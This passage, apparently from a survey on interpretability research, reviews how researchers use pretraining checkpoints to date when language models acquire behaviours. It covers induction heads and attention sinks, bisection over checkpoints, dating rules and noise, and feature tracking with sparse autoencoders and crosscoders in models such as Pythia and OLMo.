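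The finding that induction heads form before most sinks is more secure. In OLMo, three induction heads first appeared at the 23-billion-token checkpoint, and sinks first made up half the heads at the 264-billion-token checkpoint, so Xu reports a ratio of 11.5 between the two token counts. The checkpoints just before these were at 10 billion and 117 billion tokens, which means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 26, but the order is clear. In OLMoE, the induction heads were already present at the earliest available checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so we know only that they formed by then.

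Pythia's induction heads and first attention sinks were both absent at 1.1 billion tokens (step 512) and present by 6.3 billion (step 3,000). Xu writes that separating them in time would need more frequent checkpoints, but Pythia's release includes steps 1,000 and 2,000. The paper uses step 1,000 elsewhere to check its measure against chance, and the strongest induction ratio at that step was already 125. At least one induction head had therefore formed by 2.1 billion tokens, a third of the 6.3 billion reported.

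Several of the study's other findings depend less on exact dates:

- No head in the first two layers was a sink at any tested checkpoint. Sinks mostly appeared first in the middle layers and spread outwards.
- About two-thirds of the final induction heads had already passed the threshold after 0.3% to 2% of training.
- A head's output became more varied at or before the checkpoint where it qualified as an induction head. In Pythia's strongest one, the measure of variety rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens.
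- The induction heads changed during training. The earliest set and the final set shared only about a third of their combined members, whereas heads that became sinks stayed sinks.

Xu tested whether the heads that had stopped qualifying still mattered by switching them off and measuring accuracy on the repeated-pattern task. In Pythia, this lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points early in training but did not lower it at the end, by which time those heads had become sinks. One head in OLMoE had instead switched to finding earlier copies of the current token, which is a step in the same task, and removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Each model comes from a single training run, so the timing and the heads involved might well differ in another run.

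### Making missing checkpoints afterwards

If the developers saved too few checkpoints, a researcher with the full state and the batch order can resume training and save more. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) did this for OLMo 2 1B. According to its *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, AI2 restarted from the model's original starting weights and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for about 37,000 steps. Of these checkpoints, the official release includes only the starting weights and those at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, which are 21 billion tokens apart. These gaps conflict with AI2's general description of OLMo 2, in which it promises checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps, so it is worth checking the list of files before planning a study.

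Training across many processors is not perfectly repeatable, so the new checkpoints differ from the ones the original run would have produced. AI2 warns that their performance may differ slightly. Nadkarni and colleagues made extra OLMo 2 checkpoints for their own experiments and got different results when they repeated the same stretch of training. The step at which a model learns something in a rerun may therefore not be the step at which the original learned it. It is a more credible estimate for the original if the two runs give similar scores at the next checkpoint they share, and more credible still if several reruns agree.

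Saving checkpoints often in the first few per cent of training avoids much of this work. Of the facts that Nadkarni and colleagues counted as learned in early training, OLMo 2 1B got at least 80% right by step 4,000. The 7B model did so by step 3,000, about 0.3% of the way through its main training run.

Some changes come much later. OLMo 1B gained most of its sinks between 4% and 9% of the way through training. Biderman and colleagues found that the link between a number's frequency and the model's accuracy on arithmetic appeared only after step 65,000, or 45% of training, and then mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. A schedule that saves most often at the start therefore still needs regular checkpoints for the rest of the run.

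### Searching by bisection

A researcher can find a change among closely spaced checkpoints without testing every one. Bisection starts from an early checkpoint that lacks the behaviour and a late one that has it. The researcher tests the checkpoint halfway between, keeps the half of the range in which the behaviour appears, and repeats. Once the two ends are known, this takes at most eight tests for Pythia's 154 checkpoints. If OLMo 1B's 69 intermediate checkpoints are available, at most seven tests would find a 2.1-billion-token interval in which sinks came to make up half the heads.

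Bisection reliably finds where a behaviour first appears only if the behaviour does not vanish again. Suppose a model learns which river the Orrendal Bridge crosses at step 42,000, loses the fact at step 60,000 and recovers it at step 90,000. At the first checkpoint tested, near step 71,000, the model answers wrongly, so the researcher discards all earlier checkpoints and ends up at step 90,000. This is 48,000 steps after the model first learned the fact, so the researcher will search the wrong text. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used bisection on Pythia after checking that their models did not revert in this way.

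Other researchers should check too, because reversals are common. Chang and colleagues found that models can get worse at predicting particular tokens for long stretches of training. Amber's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell at first and rose later, so it could cross the same threshold twice. Bisection also cannot start if the final model lacks the behaviour. Two heads in OLMoE had induction ratios of 165 and 156 at the first checkpoint but 3 and 1 at the end, so a search that started from the final model's induction heads would have missed them.

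It is safer to test every tenth checkpoint first, bisect only where the result changes, and then test a few later checkpoints to see whether the change lasts. For Pythia, this takes about 20 to 25 tests. This method can still miss a behaviour that appears and disappears between two checkpoints tested in the first pass.

### When another checkpoint adds only noise

A model's scores vary from one checkpoint to the next even when nothing lasting has changed. If this variation is independent at each checkpoint and has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints' scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If OLMo's sinks had grown steadily by 0.9 points every 1,000 steps, a researcher would learn very little from comparing two neighbouring checkpoints.

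The whole series would still show the shape of the change, because 70 small rises look different from one jump of 63 points. Extra checkpoints can therefore be useful even when their scores are too noisy to date a change more precisely. To separate lasting setbacks from short-term variation, Chang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each token's scores. They measured the setbacks on the curve, and the variation from the spread of the raw scores in the last quarter of training.

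The amount of noise depends on the model and the stage of training. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), learning curves that started from an early OLMo 1B checkpoint fluctuated much more than those that started from later checkpoints or from the 7B model. This is inconvenient because frequent checkpoints take the fewest resources, and there is most to observe, in small models early in training.

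Rerunning part of the training is a practical way to test whether checkpoints are already close enough together. When Nadkarni and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B three times on the same short stretch of text, its accuracy on selected questions from one benchmark varied with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. A difference of that size between neighbouring checkpoints could therefore easily arise without any difference in the text. Saving checkpoints more often will not solve this problem, though testing more questions may help.

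The optimizer also limits how closely spaced checkpoints can usefully be, because it spreads each batch's effect over tens of steps. Checkpoints closer together than that cannot cleanly separate the effects of consecutive batches, although they may still show a sudden improvement on text the model has just trained on.

Low numerical precision can also cause problems. Xu had to run Pythia's early checkpoints in 32-bit precision because some attention values were too small for the 16-bit format, which made the ratios undefined. Rounding the saved weights can matter more late in training, when the weights may change very little between close checkpoints. Researchers studying those small changes should store the weights in full precision, even if that means saving half as many checkpoints.

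## Finding when a behaviour is learned

Once the checkpoints are close enough together, a researcher dates a behaviour by choosing test items, scoring every checkpoint on them, drawing a curve for each item, and applying a rule that turns the curve into a date. A different choice at any step can move the date by much more than the gap between two checkpoints.

Useful test items are ones the model gets wrong at first and right later, but few make that change at a convenient speed. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained small models for 2,000 steps and tested them every 100 steps on BLiMP, which has 67 sets of sentence pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, for example with "this sketches" instead of "this sketch". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence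 the higher probability. On 19 of the sets, accuracy already averaged at least 70% over steps 100 to 300, and on 27 it never reached 80%. Further requirements left only six sets. The paper's conclusions about grammar therefore apply to abilities that happened to develop at a measurable pace during those 2,000 steps.

The items should also be new to the model, unless the study is about memorisation. Michaelov and colleagues tested their models on words in sentences that did not appear in the training data. The wording of the prompt should stay the same at every checkpoint, because a change in wording alone can change a model's score.

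Drawing a curve for each item takes no extra computation and prevents a common misreading of average accuracy. If the average stays at 50% over several checkpoints, the model may have learned half the items thoroughly, or it may be getting different items right each time.

### Four dating rules

Suppose a researcher writes 100 questions about bridges like the invented Orrendal Bridge and tests a model every 10,000 steps, with these (also invented) results:

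| Step (thousands) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 37 | 51 | 48 | 62 | 73 | 75 | 76 | 75 | 76 |

If a score of 50% counts as correct, four common rules give four dates:

| Rule | What it picks out | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Bend of a fitted line | The point where three joined straight lines first turn upwards | About step 30,000 |
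| Steepest rise | The gain of 17 points between steps 50,000 and 60,000 | Step 60,000 |
| First correct | The first score of at least 50% | Step 70,000 |
| Correct from then on | The first score of at least 50% with no lower score after it | Step 90,000 |

The dates are up to 60,000 steps apart, which is 42% of a Pythia run and about 126 billion tokens of text.

The first-correct rule, which dates learning to the first checkpoint with a correct answer, is the simplest, but a lucky guess can produce a false date. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four possible answers and guesses independently at each of 20 checkpoints. It has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once, so the rule will almost certainly give a date for something the model never learned. Requiring three correct answers in a row lowers that chance to about 20%. Testing many questions together also helps, because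 luck tends to average out.

The step at which a behaviour counts as learned also depends on the threshold. In the invented series, a threshold of 20% gives step 50,000 and one of 70% gives step 100,000. In a real run by Muckatira and colleagues, accuracy on a group of sentence pairs testing agreement between determiners and nouns reached 70% at step 500, 80% at step 1,000 and 90% at step 1,400.

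Requiring the model to stay correct at every later checkpoint excludes brief successes, but a single bad checkpoint late in training can delay the point at which a behaviour counts as learned by tens of thousands of steps. The rule is also weakest near the end of a run, when few or no later checkpoints remain to show whether a success lasts.

The steepest-rise rule needs no threshold, but it relies on the difference between two neighbouring scores, which is often noisy. Fitting a line uses the whole curve. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) fitted three joined segments because their curves stayed flat, rose abruptly and then levelled off. They took the join between the first two as the date of emergence. This rule works badly on curves with other shapes, such as those that rise twice.

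The best rule depends on what the date is for. A researcher claiming that a model can reliably answer the questions should use the date from which it stays correct. The bend is more useful to someone looking for the text behind the change, because in the invented series most of the rise has already happened by step 90,000. That person should search the text from before the bend and throughout the rise.

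Researchers also have to choose whether to measure training in steps or tokens. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different batch sizes and fitted a formula for when induction heads appeared. Under this formula, doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps needed by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by about 55%. The choice of steps or tokens can therefore change which of two runs with different batch sizes appears to learn a behaviour first.

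### Probability scores and right-or-wrong scores

Suppose the probability of the right answer, "Vesk", after "The Orrendal Bridge crosses the river" is 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3 at four successive checkpoints, while another river has a probability of 0.35 at all four. The log-likelihood of "Vesk" climbs from −6.9 to −1.2, but the model's top answer is wrong every time. At the fifth checkpoint, "Vesk" reaches 0.4 and the other river falls to 0.3, so the top answer is now right, although the log-likelihood has risen by only another 0.3. A right-or-wrong score would date the change to the fifth checkpoint, after most of the improvement in log-likelihood had happened.

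Aoyama and colleagues observed a small delay of this kind. They gave a 125-million-parameter model random sequences that repeated, and measured how well it predicted the second copy. Accuracy started to improve slightly later than the right token's average rank among all possible tokens. They point out that the right token could climb from last place out of 50,257 to second without changing accuracy.

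When only complete answers count, a steady improvement in each token can look like a sudden jump, especially if the answers are long. If an answer has four tokens and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, it gives the full answer only 6% of the time. At 80% per token, it gives the full answer 41% of the time. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such all-or-nothing scores can make abilities seem to emerge suddenly.

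Probability scores do not always give the earlier date. For each sentence pair, Muckatira and colleagues also calculated a margin, the log-likelihood of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. On agreement between determiners and nouns, the average margin rose from −1.87 at step 100 to 0.57 at step 600 and 3.12 at step 2,000, while accuracy rose from 21% to 72% and then 90%. If each change is dated to when the score is halfway from its first value to its last, accuracy changed between steps 400 and 500, and the margin changed after step 600. Once a model prefers the grammatical sentence, the margin can keep growing without changing the accuracy, and this growth makes the margin's halfway point later.

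A margin is usually a better measure of a specific ability than the log-likelihood of the right answer alone. The probability of "Vesk" might rise only because the model has learned that river names often follow the word "river". Subtracting the log-likelihood of another river's name removes much of this effect. An average margin can still mislead, because a few pairs with large margins can outweigh many small errors. On sentences beginning with "There is", the average margin was already 1.20 at step 100, when accuracy was only 59%. Recording both the average margin and accuracy is best, since both can be calculated from the same run of the model.

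### What recurs from one model to another

The date when one model learns a behaviour would be more useful if it also held for other models. Chang and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training a 124-million-parameter model five times, each with a different seed and shuffle of the text. They scored a million tokens of unseen text at every checkpoint and dated each token to the point where its smoothed score curve first passed halfway from chance to its best value, on a logarithmic scale.

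This is a lenient definition of learning. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, chance is 1 in 50,000. If the model's best probability for a token is 1 in 12, the halfway point is about 1 in 775, and a model that gives the right token such a low probability would hardly ever produce it. The dates were still fairly consistent between runs, with an average correlation of 0.84. The token's frequency in the training text explained 76% of the variation in the dates. Adding five other features, including the token's part of speech and how well the previous four tokens predicted it, raised this only to 78%.

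The rule also assigned acquisition dates to tokens that the models never learned. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 examples that were among both the earliest 1% to be "acquired" and the 1% hardest to predict from the preceding four tokens. Of these, 96% never improved on chance by more than 5%. Their curves reached a shallow minimum early, so they also passed the halfway point early. A rule based on a model's own best score should therefore also require that score to be good.

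Individual tokens often showed sudden gains or losses at similar points in all five runs, although the text was in a different order in each run. Chang and colleagues conclude that the text used at that point in training did not cause these changes, and that models can learn some things only after learning others. If a change appears at the same stage whatever the batch order, a few unusual documents that the batch record shows in that interval are unlikely to be the cause.

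Michaelov and colleagues looked for shared stages in a much wider range of models. They analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, covering three kinds of network and two training datasets. At each checkpoint they tried to predict the model's log-likelihood for each test word from three simple quantities: how common the word was, how often it followed the four words before it, and how similar its meaning was to that of its context.

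All the models went through the same three phases. At first, their predictions came to depend heavily on how common a word was. The predictions then depended less on this and more on the preceding four words, and after that the balance changed only slowly. At the peak of the first phase, the three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the log-likelihoods, depending on the model. They still explained at least half of it later in training, even in the largest models.

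The phases came in the same order in each model but at different times, so a phase's timing in one model is a poor guide to its timing in another. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models went through them later. Counting tokens instead of steps did not make the timings agree better, because the models trained on OpenWebText generally entered each phase in fewer steps than the Pythia models, with only about a quarter as much text per step.

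In April 2026, Liu and colleagues reported a similar regularity in practical skills, which they studied using 91 tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as making a noun plural, and 38 chained simple tasks together, such as making a noun plural and then writing it in capitals. They tested ten models from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. For each model they used about 20 checkpoints from at most the first trillion tokens of training, so checkpoints in the longest runs were about 50 billion tokens apart on average.

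Most models first learned to copy and to work out whom a simple pronoun refers to. Changing the case of letters came next, then changing the form of words, translation, and finally arithmetic with several steps and other harder tasks. Most chained tasks appeared no earlier than their parts, but in 22 of 76 cases the chained task came before at least one of them. In three of these it came before both, and all three involved finding a first letter. The way the question was asked may have made the supposedly simpler task harder for the model.

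How closely the models agreed on the order depended heavily on the dating rule:

| Dating rule | Average rank correlation | Lowest for any pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| First reaches 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Reaches 80% and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| First reaches half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| First reaches 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

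Liu and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds because a weak model can quickly reach half of a very low best score without being able to do the task. That is a good reason, and Chang's unlearned tokens illustrate the same problem. But fixed thresholds probably make the agreement between models look stronger, because the team gave every task that a model never learned the same date, just after the end of training. Chained tasks that involved reversing a word usually scored zero throughout, so they tied for last place in most models. Part of the correlation therefore reflects which tasks are too hard for all the models. Restricting the calculation to tasks that both models in a pair had learned would show how much agreement in timing remains.

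### Counting what the model has read

All these dates come from checkpoints alone. With a record of the training text, researchers can also test whether a model learns familiar examples before unfamiliar ones. Muckatira and colleagues did so with their grammar tests in June 2026, looking for something like grokking, in which a network does well on its training examples long before it does well on new ones.

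From each sentence pair, they took the shortest phrases that contained the grammatical difference and the words needed to judge it, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They classed the pair as exposed if either phrase appeared in the training text for the 2,000 steps. They then compared when accuracy on exposed and unexposed pairs first reached 80%. In three runs of a 60-million-parameter model, the unexposed pairs took 100 to 900 steps longer on five of the six sets of sentences. The sixth set showed no delay in any run, and they left it out of their main analysis.

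To check whether such delays could arise by chance, the team randomly divided the same pairs into groups of the original sizes 1,000 times. For each of the five sets, the probability of a delay as long as the real one was below 5% in at least two runs. This shows that the exposed pairs were easier for the model early on, but exposure may not be the reason. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, and Chang and colleagues found that models learn common words earlier. Random grouping does not control for this. Comparing exposed and unexposed phrases with equally common words would be a fairer test.

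Muckatira and colleagues counted exposure over the whole run, so a phrase that first appeared in training at step 1,800 counted as exposed even at step 500. A researcher who has the batch order can avoid this by counting only the text used in training up to each checkpoint.

Biderman and colleagues compared how often numbers appeared in Pythia's training data with the models' accuracy on arithmetic. They used addition and multiplication questions, such as "What is 24 times 18?", in which the first number ranged from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50. They counted only how often the first number appeared. For TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, they counted the training sequences that mentioned all the important names in a question and its answer.

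Frequency began to predict accuracy only after step 65,000, and mainly in the larger models. The researchers describe this as a phase change, but a simpler explanation, at least partly, may be that the larger models had become good enough for differences in accuracy to show. Models with fewer than a billion parameters got few arithmetic questions right even with 16 worked examples in the prompt, and if a model gets nearly everything wrong, its accuracy can't vary much with frequency. Measuring the log-likelihood of the right answers would help to separate the two explanations, because it can vary even when every answer is wrong.

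A change in the mixture of text is an unlikely explanation because Pythia's developers shuffled the text. A common number made up about the same share of what the model had read by step 20,000 as by step 100,000, so counting occurrences only up to each checkpoint mainly rescales the totals for common numbers and hardly changes their ranking.

The count matters much more for rare facts. In the invented example, 83 training sequences mention the Orrendal Bridge and its river together. The model had read only 14 of them by step 41,000, but a researcher who assumed the 83 were spread evenly over the whole run would estimate about 24.

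### What prompting misses

Most of these tests give the model a prompt and score what comes next, which can underestimate what it has learned. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, compared prompting with fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task). They took checkpoints at regular intervals from the pretraining of OLMo 1B and tested each one before and after fine-tuning, with four worked examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning made three passes through 6,000 examples for each task.

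When prompted on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the original checkpoints showed no improvement throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones, and more pretraining kept helping until about step 424,000. Pretraining had evidently changed the model in ways that made the task easier to learn, although prompting had not revealed this.

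HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a description, gave the opposite result. Scores rose during pretraining without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning did not improve them even at early checkpoints where the model did badly. A researcher could therefore have found when the model learned this ability by using prompts alone.

A good score after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model already had the ability at that checkpoint, because fine-tuning teaches it something new. The model may have had the ability and learned only the format of the answers, or it may have been ready to learn the ability quickly. Sun and Dredze found signs that format matters. At early checkpoints, fine-tuned models did much better when the test questions had the same format as the fine-tuning examples, while at later ones ordinary instructions worked about as well.

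A useful control is to fine-tune the untrained model from step 0 in the same way. Its score comes from the fine-tuning examples alone, so only a later checkpoint's improvement over that score can come from pretraining. Fine-tuning on fewer examples would also leave less room for new learning. Sun and Dredze had the resources to fine-tune the checkpoints of only one fairly small model. They did not repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints may be noise.

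Results after fine-tuning may also help predict when an ability will emerge. Sun and Dredze report that Charlie Snell and colleagues found this in work done at about the same time. The full set of experiments in *Amuro & Char* took about 1,100 hours of processor time, so it makes sense to run the prompts on every checkpoint first and fine-tune only a few, starting with tasks where the prompted scores stay flat.

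## Following features and circuits inside the model across checkpoints

Once researchers know when a model's answers changed, they can look for what changed inside the model by following its parts from one checkpoint to the next. An attention head, which draws information from earlier tokens, is one of the easier parts to follow because it keeps its place in the network throughout training. Head 3 of layer 5 is the same head at every checkpoint, although what it does may change.

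The model's representations are harder to follow. For each token, every layer of Pythia 1B produces 2,048 numbers, called activations. A single activation seldom means much. A feature such as "this is a plural noun" usually corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern across all the activations, and that direction can change during training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that most features in Pythia pointed in almost unrelated directions before and after about step 1,000. If a researcher finds nothing at step 500 along the final model's plural-noun direction, the earlier model may still have represented plurals in another direction.

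### Induction heads

An induction head helps the model continue a repeated passage. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that passes on, for each position, which token came before it. The two heads form a circuit, a group of components that carry out a task together.

The usual test gives the model a random sequence of *n* tokens twice in a row. The prefix-matching score of a head *h* is the average attention it pays, during the second copy, to the token that should come next:

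$$\text{PS}(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_h(i,\;i-n+1)$$

Here *a* is the share of the head's attention that goes from position *i* to position *i* − *n* + 1, the position right after the same token in the first copy. Because the tokens are random, knowing the language does not help the model predict them.

Aoyama and colleagues used this score for their formula for when induction heads form. They fitted it to small models with many combinations of batch size and sequence length, with 30 checkpoints from each over a billion tokens. The number of steps *U* depends only on the number of sequences per batch, *B*, and the number of tokens per sequence, *C*:

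$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

For Pythia's batches this gives about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. That is compatible with Xu's measurements, which put the first induction head in Pythia 1B between steps 512 and 1,000. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference to the timing. The timing also hardly changed when the team repeated six of the settings with three seeds each. OLMo's regular checkpoints start too late to study when induction heads form, because the first comes after 4 billion tokens.

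Whether induction heads form also depends on repetition in the training text. The team trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often a token recurred within a sequence and how reliably the same token followed it. When 10% of positions held a recurring token, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time. If the same token followed only 10% of the time, they never formed, even when 90% of positions held a recurring token.

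Ordinary text contains this kind of repetition everywhere, so searching the batches around step 390 for a few documents that created the induction heads would probably be a waste of time.

### A separate dictionary for each checkpoint

Features have no fixed place in the network, so researchers first have to find them, often with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a model's activations. Its encoder turns the activations for one token into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the few active features. The set of directions is called a dictionary. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

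One way to follow features is to train a new autoencoder at every checkpoint and match the results. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did this for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, using four layers of each model at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the same text through every checkpoint and collect the activations.
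2. Train an autoencoder for each layer at each checkpoint. Theirs allowed 32 active features per token.
3. Record how strongly each feature responds to each of 20,000 fixed tokens, and discard features that respond to fewer than 0.5% of them.
4. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, calculate the correlation between the responses of every earlier feature and every later one. Pair the features one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible.
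5. Keep the pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. Count an unpaired later feature as born and an unpaired earlier one as dead, and join the pairs into life histories.

Matching features by their responses works even when their directions rotate. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead matches them by direction, with a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.7. This is reasonable because both dictionaries describe the same model, but it could miss most matches between distant checkpoints. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the final directions of 51 long-lived features in Pythia-160M with their directions from step 1,000, the model's loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features.

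A feature counted as persistent if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 such features and the larger one had 49. Of these, 37 in the smaller model and 29 in the larger were already present at step 1,000. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the features whose activity was spread most widely across tokens at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the most narrowly active features.

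They conclude that the first 1% of training largely settles which features will persist. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the definition of persistence favours early features. A feature that first appears at step 80,000 can be present at only three checkpoints, which is too few to qualify. The team also reports that under a stricter rule, requiring presence at all six checkpoints, every persistent feature dates from step 1,000 or before, but the rule guarantees this result because step 1,000 is one of the six.

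The same caution applies to their finding that new features appear about 40 times faster per step in the first 1,000 steps than later. The first interval is 1,000 steps long and the second is 9,000, so if matching failed for the same number of features in both and no new features actually formed, the apparent rate per step would fall ninefold.

### Features that only look new

Feature matching can fail often. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random seed. In one case, two autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Anyone who treated these as autoencoders from two different checkpoints would conclude that 70% of the features had disappeared and as many new ones had formed, even though the model had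 not changed.

A feature can therefore seem new because the earlier dictionary missed it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features that fail to recur across dictionaries have weak individual effects and cluster in regions of the activation space that do recur. Different dictionaries seem to divide the same region in different ways, so it may be safer to report that a region has become active than that a particular feature has appeared.

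One control is to train two autoencoders with different seeds at the same checkpoint and match their features by the same rule. The share of features left unmatched estimates how many births and deaths come from the method alone. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with additional seeds and found that the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%. But two runs can find similar numbers of persistent features without finding the same ones.

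The activity cut-off can also make an existing feature look new. A feature that responds to 0.4% of tokens at one checkpoint and 0.6% at the next counts as new, yet about a third of the persistent features were already weakly active at step 0, before any training. Rare features never count as active under this rule, so a feature specific to the Orrendal Bridge would be missed at every checkpoint.

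A dictionary can also stop working partway through training. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction harmed the model's performance more than replacing them with their average. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data barely helped. The activations had changed so that most of their variation lay in about 13 dimensions, and this kind of autoencoder could no longer describe them. The feature deaths therefore don't show that the model lost hundreds of abilities. Checking how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations at every checkpoint would catch such a failure before anyone counts feature deaths.

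### One crosscoder for several checkpoints

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes the activations of several checkpoints as input and represents them with a single list of features, so researchers don't have to match separate dictionaries afterwards. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used crosscoders to study how Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual BLOOM 1B learn to make verbs agree with their subjects.

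They chose checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion and 4 billion tokens because Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% across that range, and added one near the end of training, at 286 billion. They then ran 400 million tokens of text through pairs and triplets of these checkpoints, collected activations from the middle layer, and trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on each pair or triplet.

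If *x* with a superscript *c* stands for the activations at checkpoint *c*, the crosscoder calculates the feature strengths *f* and the rebuilt activations as follows:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{c} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big) \qquad \hat x^{c} = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^{c}_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Every checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder weights, *W*, but they all share *f*. Training minimises

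$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lVert x^{c}-\hat x^{c}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\lVert W^{c}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises active features in proportion to the length of their direction at each checkpoint. If a feature doesn't help to rebuild the activations of an early checkpoint, training shrinks its direction there towards zero. Researchers can therefore use the lengths to track features. A feature has appeared if its direction is short early and long later, persisted if it stays long, and vanished if it shrinks towards zero. The direction can rotate freely between checkpoints and still be matched to the same feature.

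These lengths show how much a feature contributes to the activations, which need not be how much it contributes to the answer. For the second question, Bayazit and colleagues compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong next word, such as "have" and "has" after "The octopi":

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right})$$

The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the change in *m* when the researcher sets that feature to zero. It is positive if the feature was helping. Testing 16,384 features separately would take too long, so the team estimated all the effects together from gradients. The relative indirect effect is then each checkpoint's share of the total:

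$$\text{RelIE}^{c}_i = \frac{|\text{IE}^{c}_i|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}^{c'}_i|}$$

These are some of the results for Pythia 1B:

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns, mostly for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
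| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Because the scoring formula uses absolute values, a feature that helps early and hurts later can look the same as one that helps throughout. The scores are also shares, so they don't show whether the total effect was large or small.

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model moves from detecting particular words and endings to detecting broader grammatical categories, and that this shift continues after accuracy has levelled off. In BLOOM, many early features responded to one language and later ones to several. Languages written in the Latin alphabet shared clearly more features at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features.

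Their examples show the trend, but unevenly. Of the nine important features they class as specific to the end of Pythia's training, two detect line breaks and one had no clear interpretation. Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, and had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features. Complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in when features peaked.

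Their study also shows how much the timing depends on what is measured. Features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000 in Pythia-6.9B, and features for repeated patterns appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The induction heads themselves start to form at about step 390, according to Aoyama's formula. Both findings can be right, since a head may copy tokens long before a middle layer has separate features for the patterns involved.

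A crosscoder can still misrepresent a feature's history, for example by merging two unrelated features or splitting one in two. Ge and colleagues argue that training discourages both, but they saw some splitting among very active features. A split could look like one feature disappearing as another appears. Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoders also reconstructed activations less well at later checkpoints. In the Pythia triplet, replacing the real activations with the reconstructed ones raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 at 286 billion. Part of the difference arises because the early model predicts badly anyway, but the crosscoder may also be missing features of the final model.

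### How the output layer affects the date

A model can represent something before its answers reveal it. The last step in a prediction is the output layer, a matrix with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the product of its row *w* and the hidden state *h*, the model's final activations. Between two checkpoints the score changes by

$$\Delta(h\cdot w) = \Delta h\cdot w + h\cdot\Delta w + \Delta h\cdot\Delta w$$

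so an answer can improve because the hidden state changed, because the output layer changed, or because both did.

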